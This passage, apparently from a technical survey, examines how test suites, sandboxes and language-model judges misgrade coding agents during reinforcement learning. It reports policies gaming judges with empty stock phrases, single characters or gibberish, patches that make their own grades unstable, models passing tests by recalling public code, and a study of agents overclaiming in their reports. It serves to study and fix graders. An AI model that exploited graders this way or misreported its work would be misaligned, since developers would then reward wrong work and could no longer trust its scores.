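In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a developer could work out. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. In the other review, five engineers assessed each flagged task and identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

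Most of the defects could make correct solutions fail. Low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, was the main label for 4.1% of the benchmark in the agent-assisted review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Yu and colleagues had a much higher figure, strengthening the tests on 64.7% of their sample from the same benchmark, but they counted a task if even one accepted patch failed a new test, and they inspected for unfair tests only on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it probably missed many weak suites, which record wrong patches as successes.

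Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, later reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. They counted each task once, under its main defect. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or its environment. Another 141 had tests that depended on something missing from the instructions, and 34 had insufficient tests. In one task with an unstated requirement, from the security scanner vuls, two AI systems followed the instructions and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending.

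Engineers fixed most of the unstated requirements by adding about a sentence to the instructions. They didn't write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose tests were insufficient. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks, so the tests rejected little, if any, of that model's correct work, but the score doesn't show how much of the accepted work was wrong.

### Checking strict tests by loosening them

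It is harder to show that a test suite is too strict than that it is too weak. One wrong patch that passes shows that a suite is too weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task's description and tests and decide whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. They flagged a task if both answers were no.

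Among tasks that people had already assessed, the pair flagged 89% of those with strict tests and 4% of those without. These tasks were clear cases, so the pair may do worse on borderline ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

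To check whether those low scores just meant that the flagged tasks were hard, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on these tasks. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' requirements on details the task description left open. Each loosened suite still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference patch and the patches that had passed before. Of the failed patches, 61% passed the loosened suites.

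Loosening a fair test also lets more patches through, so for comparison the researchers forced Claude to relax one requirement in each of a set of tasks that neither model had flagged. This let through 29% of the failed patches, most of them on five tasks. On four of those five, the patches the researchers examined fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong in the same way. The gap between 61% and 29% still suggests that the original tests rejected a good deal of correct work, though it doesn't show exactly how much.

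### What each defect rewards in training

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the `unique` task. Three are correct, three use `sorted(set(items))`, and two do not work at all. If the tests check the order of the items, only the three correct patches pass. GRPO gives each of those an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. With the original weak suite, six patches pass and each gets +0.58. The update then makes the sorted version more likely, and the reward does not favour the complete fix over it. If this happens on many tasks, the policy can learn to handle only the example in the issue.

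The errors in Yu and colleagues' sample fit that description, and the researchers suggest that training on test results may encourage such shallow fixes. But they didn't train a model to test this, and people often write incomplete fixes too.

Strict tests can penalize correct work. If all eight patches for the pylint task are correct but only one gives its new function the name the tests require, `get_annotation`, the update reinforces that patch and discourages the other seven. As Aggarwal and Hu note, an agent that satisfies an unstated requirement must have guessed it, inferred it from the repository or remembered it from earlier training. Inferring a name from a project's conventions is a useful skill, but remembering the original patch does little to help a user with a new problem.

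OpenAI found evidence that models can pass such tests by remembering public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI also found that models that had seen a task during training were more likely to pass tests that check for requirements missing from the description. If developers used such tests for reward, they would reinforce recall of public code. Repeated training on the same task could also teach a policy the required name without making it better at the underlying problem.

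Wide tests create a different incentive. On the SymPy task, only a patch that goes beyond the request can earn a reward. A policy trained on many such tasks might learn to make changes that users did not ask for. Often, though, no rollout in a group will happen to meet the hidden requirement, so the group will provide no training signal.

The audits by OpenAI and by Yu and colleagues cover benchmarks, but developers build training tasks from pull requests in much the same way. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a system for training coding agents, rejected 17.6% of tasks because their tests were too restrictive, and Rajan found many weak test suites by attacking training tasks.

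### One suite with both defects

A suite can be too loose about one thing and too strict about another. Suppose the maintainer who fixed `unique` also made it return an empty list when it receives `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and added a test for that. The issue doesn't mention `None`, so a patch that raises an error in this case is still correct, but it fails the test.

| Patch | Resolves the issue | Three original tests | With the `None` test added | With the `None` and order tests added |
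|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order, raises an error on `None` | yes | pass | fail | fail |
| Keeps the order, handles `None` | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| `sorted(set(items))` | no | pass | fail | fail |
| `sorted(set(items or []))` | no | pass | pass | fail |

With the `None` test added, the suite rejects a correct patch and accepts a wrong one. Adding the order test as well removes the false positive, but the correct patch that raises an error still fails. Fixing this false negative requires either removing the `None` test or adding its requirement to the issue.

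The same limit applies to any suite in which every test must pass. Wu and colleagues explain that adding tests to such a suite can only shrink the set of patches it accepts. For a fixed set of patches, added tests therefore cannot raise the false-positive rate or lower the false-negative rate. Youden's J improves only if the false-positive rate falls by more than the false-negative rate rises.

When a policy is usually right, adding a test can raise J and still reject more correct rollouts than wrong ones. Suppose a suite accepts all correct rollouts and half of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.5. A new test rejects a further 20% of all wrong rollouts, along with 5% of the correct ones, which raises J to 0.65. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the new test rejects 20 wrong rollouts and 45 correct ones out of every 1,000 rollouts.

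Loosening a test so that correct patches pass can also let wrong ones pass. In one pylint task, Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint. Every correct patch passes, but so would a patch that used `/tmp/pylint`, even though nothing in the issue supports that path.

Nobody has published a count of tasks whose tests both pass wrong patches and fail right ones. OpenAI's engineers often gave a single SWE-Bench Pro task several labels, which suggests that the two defects occur together. On SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues strengthened 251 suites, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 as too strict. If the defects were unrelated, about 59 of the 500 tasks would have both, but the real overlap could be larger or smaller.

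Writing a test suite that accepts correct patches and rejects wrong ones is much harder than writing one that recognises the reference patch. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) tested AI-written suites on 619 tasks, using collections of correct and incorrect patches. The best setup produced suites that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 59.3% of the tasks, but only 9.2% of the tasks got a suite that also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. This standard is demanding because a single misjudged patch counts as failure, and the labels came from official tests that have faults of their own. Even so, the gap shows why a new suite needs to be tried on both wrong patches and correct patches that differ from the reference.

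## Tests and sandboxes that give different results on the same patch

A missing test or an unfair one gives a patch the same grade every time. Other errors come and go between runs. Suppose an agent fixes `unique` with `list(set(items))`, and the hidden test uses words:

```python
assert unique(["pear", "fig", "pear"]) == ["pear", "fig"]
```

The order of words in a Python set depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python picks each time it starts. This wrong patch therefore passes in roughly half of runs, while the correct patch always passes.

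A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on unchanged code. The test above is flaky only on the wrong patch, but many tests are flaky on correct code too. Some expect the items of a set or the files in a folder to come in a certain order. Others read the clock and fail around midnight or in another time zone. Others may contact a website that is down, depend on a race between two threads, or hit their time limit on a busy machine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, screened SWE-Gym, a public collection of Python tasks for training agents. Most of the unstable tasks they removed had tests that depended on set order, hash seeds or hidden time-zone conversions. Language models used as judges can also vary between runs, for other reasons.

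### Flaky tests, sandbox settings and sandbox failures

The training system runs the agent's code and the tests in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Some tests always pass in one sandbox and always fail in another. In *Sandman*, a paper on Amazon's sandbox service for training agents, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted these tests separately from flaky tests. They graded the reference patches of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under 16 combinations of eight settings, including CPU limits, network access, hash seed and time zone.

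The grade never changed for 481 of the tasks. For 15, it depended on the settings, usually on whether the tests could reach the internet. Two tasks were flaky, and the last two failed consistently because of their container images. In SWE-Gym, the grade depended on the settings for 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%). Twenty-two tasks from the modin library ran out of memory with 8 GiB but passed with 16 GiB.

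A sandbox can also fail before any test runs, for example because its image takes too long to download or the disk is full. Retrying is safe in this case because there is no test result that a second run could change by luck.

Reusing a sandbox can also change results, because one patch can leave behind files or processes that affect the next. When Yan and colleagues planted such leftovers and restored only the repository's files between gradings, 64 of 787 grades were wrong. None were wrong when they also restored other parts of the system that graders tend to change, or started afresh where that failed.

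### How small failure rates add up

Because every test must pass, one spurious failure rejects a correct patch. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs, the chance that a correct patch passes all of them is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, so the suite rejects 18% of correct patches. To keep that figure below 1%, each test could fail spuriously only about once in 20,000 runs.

This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If all 200 always failed together, for example because of a lost connection, the suite would reject only 0.1% of correct patches. Real suites are somewhere between these two cases.

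Spurious failures also reject some wrong patches that would otherwise have passed, but this offsets little of the harm. If spurious failures are equally likely for correct and wrong patches, both acceptance rates shrink by 18%, and so does the difference between them, Youden's J. For a suite with a 10% false-positive rate and no false negatives, J would fall from 0.9 to 0.74.

The damage is easiest to see when the policy is strong enough that all eight rollouts in a group are correct. Accurate grades would then give every rollout an advantage of zero. With this suite, at least one of the eight fails spuriously in 80% of such groups. When exactly one fails, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

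### What retries let through

Rerunning the suite after a failure and accepting the patch if any run passes rejects fewer correct patches, but it also accepts more patches with intermittent bugs. With up to three runs, the suite above would accept 99% of correct patches. But if a patch has a race condition that causes a failure in 60% of runs, the chance of accepting it rises from 40% with one run to 78% with up to three (1 − 0.6³).

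| Rule | Accepts a correct patch that fails spuriously in 18% of runs | Accepts a wrong patch whose bug appears in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 82% | 40% |
| Any pass in three runs | 99% | 78% |
| At least two passes in three runs | 91% | 35% |
| Three passes in three runs | 55% | 6% |

A majority vote improves on a single run in both columns, but it triples the compute needed for grading and still accepts a third of the racy patches. Retrying only the tests that have also failed on the reference patch would take less compute. If a test fails on the agent's patch but has never failed on the reference patch, the agent's patch is the more likely cause.

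### Rerun filters and their limits

Developers can also remove unstable tasks before training starts. Li and colleagues ran each task's reference patch three times in separate sandboxes, changing the random seed and shuffling the order of the tests. They kept a task only if the tests gave identical results in all three runs. This removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym (166 tasks) and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, leaving 3,472 tasks for training.

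Three runs reliably catch only the flakiest tests. A test that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance (0.95³) of passing all three, and a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once takes 59 runs. The 200-test suite above would pass all three runs 55% of the time, even though it rejects almost a fifth of correct patches. Changing the seed and the test order helps because it exposes failures that identical reruns might never show.

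Lenient screening can make the problem worse by admitting tasks whose reference patch passes only some of the time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training pipeline from the company Prime Intellect that retries a failed reference patch up to ten times. If one pass is enough to admit a task, a task whose reference patch fails half the time would have a 99.9% chance of being admitted.

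Rerunning tests on only the reference patch also misses tests that are flaky only on a wrong patch. The `unique` test at the start of this section would pass every such rerun. Fixing the hash seed would make its result on the wrong patch repeatable, but the wrong patch could then pass every time.

Li and colleagues handled network access separately. They directed package installations to a private, unchanging copy of the package index. For tests that contact websites, they recorded the requests and responses while the reference patch ran, then replayed the responses during training. If a later request doesn't match the recording, the system reports an error and excludes the task. This is sensible because a correct patch might make a request that the reference patch never made.

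Their method depends more than usual on repeatable results. It returns the sandbox to an earlier point in a rollout, has the policy try a different action and finish the task from there, and uses the difference between the two attempts' final rewards as the advantage. A spurious failure in either attempt corrupts that difference.

They also tried two alternative attempts per decision and averaged their rewards. Each attempt produces its own patch, so the average smooths out the policy's randomness along with any randomness in the tests. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 10% of replayed steps with outputs recorded in other runs, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 36.2% to 34.8% with one alternative, and from 36.6% to 35.4% with two. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of half a point may be chance. The comparison with ordinary GRPO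 doesn't test the rerun filter, because both methods trained on filtered tasks.

### Running old evaluations again

Ding and colleagues measured how often the same patch gets a different grade when it is tested again. They used the public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code and test results help decide which versions to build on. They picked 1,929 evaluations, each of one agent version on one SWE-bench Verified task, and ran the tests on each stored patch six times. They gave three of the runs four CPUs each and the other three a quarter of a CPU each, to imitate a heavily loaded machine.

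The repeated runs disagreed with each other on only two of the 1,929 evaluations, both from the same Sphinx task. Another 23 evaluations disagreed with the original record in all six runs. Seven of these differed because the list of required tests had later changed, and nine because Sphinx tests needed to fetch a web page and the researchers' sandboxes were offline. The remaining seven, all from one Django task, had no clear explanation.

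Those seven evaluations passed in all 42 runs on the first machine but failed in all 42 when a colleague repeated the whole exercise on a second. The logs contained the same kind of database error as the original records. All seven evaluations are of django-10097, one of two tasks whose official tests Yan and colleagues found to accept an empty patch. Grades on this task may therefore depend more on the machine than on the patch. Rebuilding the container images changed the majority result for another 16 evaluations (0.8%), and for half of these the test runner's version also changed.

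Results disagreed far less when tests were rerun on the same machine than when the machine, image or network access changed. A developer who measures flakiness by grading patches twice in the same sandbox will miss most of it.

None of these differences changed which agent version scored best or how the system's three variants ranked. But the best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 grades would have had to change to reverse the choice. Training has no such margin, because each grade affects the update directly. The sample was also narrow, with 1,399 of the evaluations from Django and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy.

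Their other study used accepted patches for SWE-Bench Pro to test whether cutting off the network during grading would cause correct work to fail. None of the 281 patches they could check failed, but the cutoff really changed the grading conditions for only 59 of them, all in Go. With so few, the true rejection rate could still be almost 5%. A follow-up on more Go tasks was inconclusive because an intermittent crash in one project affected two agents' patches and also a run of the reference patch.

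The researchers also tested 11 Go tasks, which they chose because the reference patches change which outside packages the project uses. They supplied the offline sandbox with the packages that each reference patch needs. The reference patches then passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 previously accepted patches failed in every run. In one task, three models had each added a version of a package that the reference patch didn't use, and the sandbox couldn't download it. All six patches passed once the researchers supplied their packages. This shows that the reference patch can pass on every task in a sandbox that still rejects correct alternatives, but 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because the tasks were not chosen at random.

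### Sandbox failures during training

Sandbox failures can be much more common than flaky tests. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent whose predecessor crashed often and progressed slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit of early rollouts then found that the sandbox had caused at least one failure in about 16% of them.

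Disks that were about 95% full caused part of this. The machines were constantly deleting old container images to make room, and 6% to 7% of rollouts timed out. Separately, settings applied at sandbox startup overrode those the graders needed, which reversed the grade on another 6% to 7% of samples. After the team fixed both problems, the overall error rate fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer.

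That is a large improvement, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the team was changing other parts of its training at the same time. The reversed grades may also have done more harm than the timeouts, since they could reward wrong work.

Yan and colleagues saw much less trouble once tests were running. During one of their training experiments, on 86 tasks that had passed preliminary checks, they graded thousands of patches twice. In fresh sandboxes, all 2,103 pairs of grades matched. In reused sandboxes, the two grades differed for four of 3,646 patches, three because of a fault in one sandbox and one because of a flaky test. Sandboxes failed to start more often, in almost 9% of attempts in one set of runs, nearly always because a service that approves new sandboxes was unreachable.

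They also compared six pairs of training runs with and without a revised grading system. Runs with the revised system scored 2.3 percentage points lower on tasks held out from training. But the revision removed three training tasks, reused sandboxes and added access controls all at once, and a cap on the number of sandboxes made about half the gradings wait. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of any single change.

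None of these studies isolates the effect of natural flakiness on training. That would require two matched training runs on the same tasks, one using grades from a single test run and the other using grades confirmed by many reruns on several machines.

### One lost rollout or a whole group

If an outage hits all eight rollouts in a group and each receives a 0, GRPO ignores the group, as it does any group with identical grades. The outage wastes computing time but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. (Reversing every grade in a mixed group, as some experiments do on purpose, is different because it also reverses every advantage.)

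An outage that hits only some rollouts does more harm. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight are correct. With accurate grades, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one correct rollout loses its sandbox and gets a 0, its advantage becomes −0.77. If all eight are correct and the outage hits four, those four get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, although the only difference between them is which machine they ran on.

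Whole-group outages do more harm under older methods, which compare each reward with a second network's estimate. If that network predicts an average reward of 0.8 and an outage sets every reward to 0, the update makes all eight rollouts less likely. Even under GRPO, a developer who removes tasks that the policy never solves might discard a good task after a few outages.

### When to drop a rollout

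The training system should give a rollout a 0 if the policy's work failed, and drop or repeat it if the machine failed. Song and colleagues drop rollouts whose container never starts, which is an easy case. Yan and colleagues' system gives a 0 for failed tests but retries any infrastructure failure it recognises, and has the policy make a new attempt if the retries produce no verdict.

A patch that cannot be applied to the repository also scores 0, but only after a second try. Some container images come with edits to the project's files that can prevent a good patch from applying. In a short trial, the grader had to undo such edits in 165 of 640 gradings, all from six tasks. Without that step, about a quarter of the patches would have scored 0 before any test ran.

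Timeouts and memory failures are harder to classify because either the machine or the patch can cause them. Scoring every timeout as 0 penalises correct patches that ran on an overloaded machine. If every timeout is dropped instead, patches with endless loops go unpunished, and a policy whose wrong patches often hang would receive too little correction. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the run on an idle machine and score it 0 if it times out again. Running the reference patch under the same conditions is a further check, since a timeout there suggests that the machine is the cause.

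Dropping unfinished rollouts shifts training towards lighter tasks, because tasks with large images or slow tests fail to finish more often.

### Can a policy influence flakiness?

A policy can affect how often its patches pass, because flakiness depends on the code as well as the test. A patch with a race condition that passes 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.4, while a patch with a bug that fails the tests every time gets 0. If the policy rarely finds a correct solution, training will favour the patch with the race condition. Accepting a patch that passes any of three runs would raise that patch's average reward to 0.78.

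Time limits push the policy towards faster code. That is useful if users care about speed, but otherwise failing a correct patch for being slow is a grading error that the policy learns to avoid. The effect may be small when the limits are generous. In Ding and colleagues' runs with a quarter of a CPU, the majority result changed only for the two evaluations that were already unstable.

There is some evidence that AI agents use patterns that can make tests flaky more often than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) searched Python test files from pull requests by AI agents and by people for patterns such as fixed delays, random numbers, the current time and opening files. The agents' files scored 0.41 on this count and the human ones 0.30. However, many tests that open files are stable, and a longer file has more chances to contain a pattern, so the difference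 doesn't show that the agents' tests fail unpredictably more often. The difference matters mainly where developers use AI-written tests as graders, because an agent's own tests normally don't decide its reward.

Yan and colleagues observed a more direct case. Some agents' patches installed placeholder packages and then passed or failed depending on which user account ran the tests. The reference patches for those tasks would not have revealed this. The case shows only that a patch can make its own grade unstable, and none of these studies tracked whether patches become less stable during training.

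## Language models as graders

Developers use language models as judges when tests can't grade the work, when nobody can run the tests, or when a simple rule would reject too many correct answers.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A judge produces text, which the training system must convert to a number. In the simplest setup, the judge sees the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then replies YES or NO, which the system converts to 1 or 0. A judge can also score a response from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two responses.

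With a rubric, the judge grades each criterion separately and the system combines the results, for example by taking the share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric for a memo on a contract dispute has five criteria, one of which is giving the deadline for filing a claim. A memo that meets three of them scores 0.6. If the judge wrongly credits it with a fourth, it scores 0.8, so a single mistake changes the reward less than it would under pass-or-fail grading. But if the judge credits every memo in a group with giving the deadline, whether or not it does, every memo gets the same 0.2 for that criterion. The advantages then contain no information about deadlines, and training does not teach the policy to include them.

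### Variation and bias

Judges have two faults, variation and bias. A judge varies when it gives the same output different verdicts on repeated runs, which happens because language models normally choose each word partly at random. A judge is biased when it consistently misjudges a certain kind of output, such as wrong answers in a confident tone. Bias is a systematic error in Egashira and colleagues' sense, so a policy can learn to trigger it.

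Recent measurements of variation in model graders' verdicts differ widely. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines how honestly agents report their own work. In 774 runs, the agent had not opened every file it was supposed to cover, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or claimed full coverage. The researchers repeated each judgement eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

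Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found much less stability with two small, older OpenAI models. Each model judged 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate was above 20% on about a quarter of the pairs. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which the two answers were similar in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. The order of the answers also changed from trial to trial, so some of the apparent randomness may be a preference for whichever answer came first.

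Yagubyan calculated that it takes 11 votes for the judge to match its own majority verdict from 50 trials 95% of the time, but that verdict may be wrong.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows that a judge can be highly consistent without being accurate. The study tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, the strongest bias of any judge, yet it scored above 0.95 on a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable and strongly biased. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, but not uniformly. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split, while GPT-5.4 was about eight points off.

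A developer can easily counter position bias by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and discarding verdicts that change. A judge that grades one response at a time has no position bias, but it may favour certain wording or formatting, and there is no similarly simple check for that.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the test set. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences between two chatbot answers at nearly the same rate, 84% and 85%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66% and Gemini 96%. Tests like JudgeBench are more relevant for a developer who wants to reward correct work.

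### What voting does

Suppose a judge accepts a certain wrong answer with probability 0.3 each time, and its verdicts are independent. A majority vote over five verdicts then accepts the answer only 16% of the time. If rewriting the answer in a style the judge favours raises the probability to 0.7, the majority vote accepts it 84% of the time.

| Answer | One verdict | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
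|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain style | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| Wrong, favoured style | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| Correct | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote moves the chance that an answer is accepted towards 0% if it starts below 50% and towards 100% if it starts above. Voting therefore reduces random errors when the grader is usually right, but makes a biased verdict more certain. Five votes raise Youden's J from 0.60 to 0.83 for answers in the plain style, but lower it from 0.20 to 0.15 if every wrong answer uses the favoured style.

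Voting also increases the reward a policy can gain from the bias. With one verdict per answer, switching a wrong answer to the favoured style raises its average reward by 0.40. With a majority vote over five verdicts, the gain is 0.67. A developer could instead use the share of YES votes as the reward, which would reduce the randomness without increasing the gain, but the policy would still gain 0.40 from the style.

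### Stock phrases that earn full reward

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a language model judge accepted responses that contained no answer. They discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B comparing each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

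The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, using questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in four languages. None contained an answer, so each time a judge accepted one, it was a false positive.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
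| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Ordinary accuracy tests gave little indication of this. Qwen2.5-72B judged about 94% of answers correctly on VerifyBench, a standard test of answer checking, and its verdicts on ordinary responses agreed closely with those of human graders. Such tests consist mostly of real attempts at a solution, but a policy in training can also submit responses that don't attempt one.

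Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models acting as judges sometimes accept an empty answer because they solve the question themselves, find that their own answer matches the reference answer, and reply YES without properly checking the response. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. An experiment partly supports the idea. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

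Voting did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had each of four judges reason step by step and took the majority of its five verdicts. The average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because they introduced the reasoning and the voting together, the results don't show how much each contributed. A panel of different models might not solve the problem either, since the same phrases fooled judges from several companies.

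Training the judge on counterexamples worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average, although none had appeared among the fragments. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. However, these tests used fixed phrases, and a policy trained against the repaired judge might find a different weakness.

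These judges all date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may well reject these particular phrases. The result of the training run is more lasting, because the policy found the weakness without anyone looking for it.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

In mathematics, language-model judges are most useful for rechecking answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Such checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones that are written in an unexpected way. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used checker. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by differences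 in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't a false-negative rate. The sample came from four attempts at each of about 250,000 problems. If nearly all of the other attempts were correct and accepted, the false-negative rate was about 10%. It would be higher if many of them were wrong or gave no answer in the required format.

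TinyV is a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to output True or False. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, so it adds only 6% to the computation needed for training. In a comparison on 5,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TinyV added scored 68.7% on a set of problems with hard-to-check answers, against 58.6% with Prime Verifier alone. On three standard benchmarks, the differences were about one percentage point, and Prime Verifier alone scored higher on one of them.

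The team chose the training problems because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected answers to them, so the benefit on ordinary problems would probably be smaller. But they also scored the three standard benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have hidden some of the benefit there. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, instead used TinyV to recheck a random sample of a rule-based checker's rejections and estimate its false-negative rate.

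A judge that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected can only turn rejections into acceptances. It lowers the false-negative rate but can't lower the false-positive rate. Suppose the checker accepts no wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones, and the judge accepts 60% of those rejected correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, then out of every 1,000 rollouts the judge accepts 42 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. If the policy is right only 5% of the time, the judge accepts about 4 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones. The judge's false-positive rate therefore matters most early in training. Every strange output the policy tries will also reach the judge, because the rule-based checker will have rejected it.

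### More accurate on a fixed set, easier to exploit in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested what happens when such a judge has a weakness. They first measured three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and about 22% on the hardest dataset. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

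The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker alone and with two judges as a second opinion. One judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was the same model fine-tuned to check answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recognised 62% of the correct answers, compared with 49% for the original model. Of the answers the fine-tuned judge accepted, 73% were correct, compared with 68% for the original.

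| Grader in training | Trained model's best average over six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 |
| With the off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 |
| With the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

The less accurate judge produced the better model. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations, while the policy's real performance fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. Huang and colleagues measured real performance by having GPT-4o regrade samples of the policy's answers. Since Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-4o also accepts some empty answers, the real drop in performance may have been steeper.

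Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges with 13 kinds of junk answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge was easier to fool after fine-tuning. For example, misleading openings that claimed the answer was correct succeeded 35% of the time, up from 22%. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because the team also gave its fine-tuned judges a different prompt, which included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question made judges much easier to fool.

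The off-the-shelf judge was also vulnerable, accepting empty symbols in 24% of attacks, yet the policy never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger policy or a longer run might have found it. A training run without visible cheating is therefore only weak evidence that a judge is sound.

A judge can be both accurate and hard to exploit. Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B, was more accurate than either of the two above on the fixed set, and each kind of attack in the main comparison fooled it about 1% of the time or less. When the team trained a policy with it, the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to xVerify giving its verdict directly, with no chain of reasoning for a misleading answer to influence. But a direct verdict isn't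 enough by itself, because Zhao and colleagues' prompt also asked for a bare YES or NO, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two thirds of the empty answers. The examples a judge learns from probably matter at least as much.

### Predicting test results without running the tests

Instead of running the tests, a judge can also read the code and the tests and predict which tests would pass. For the `unique` task, it would have to predict from the code alone that `sorted(set(items))` fails the test on `[3, 1, 3]`. This avoids the cost and failures of sandboxes, but the judge can make mistakes that running the code would not.

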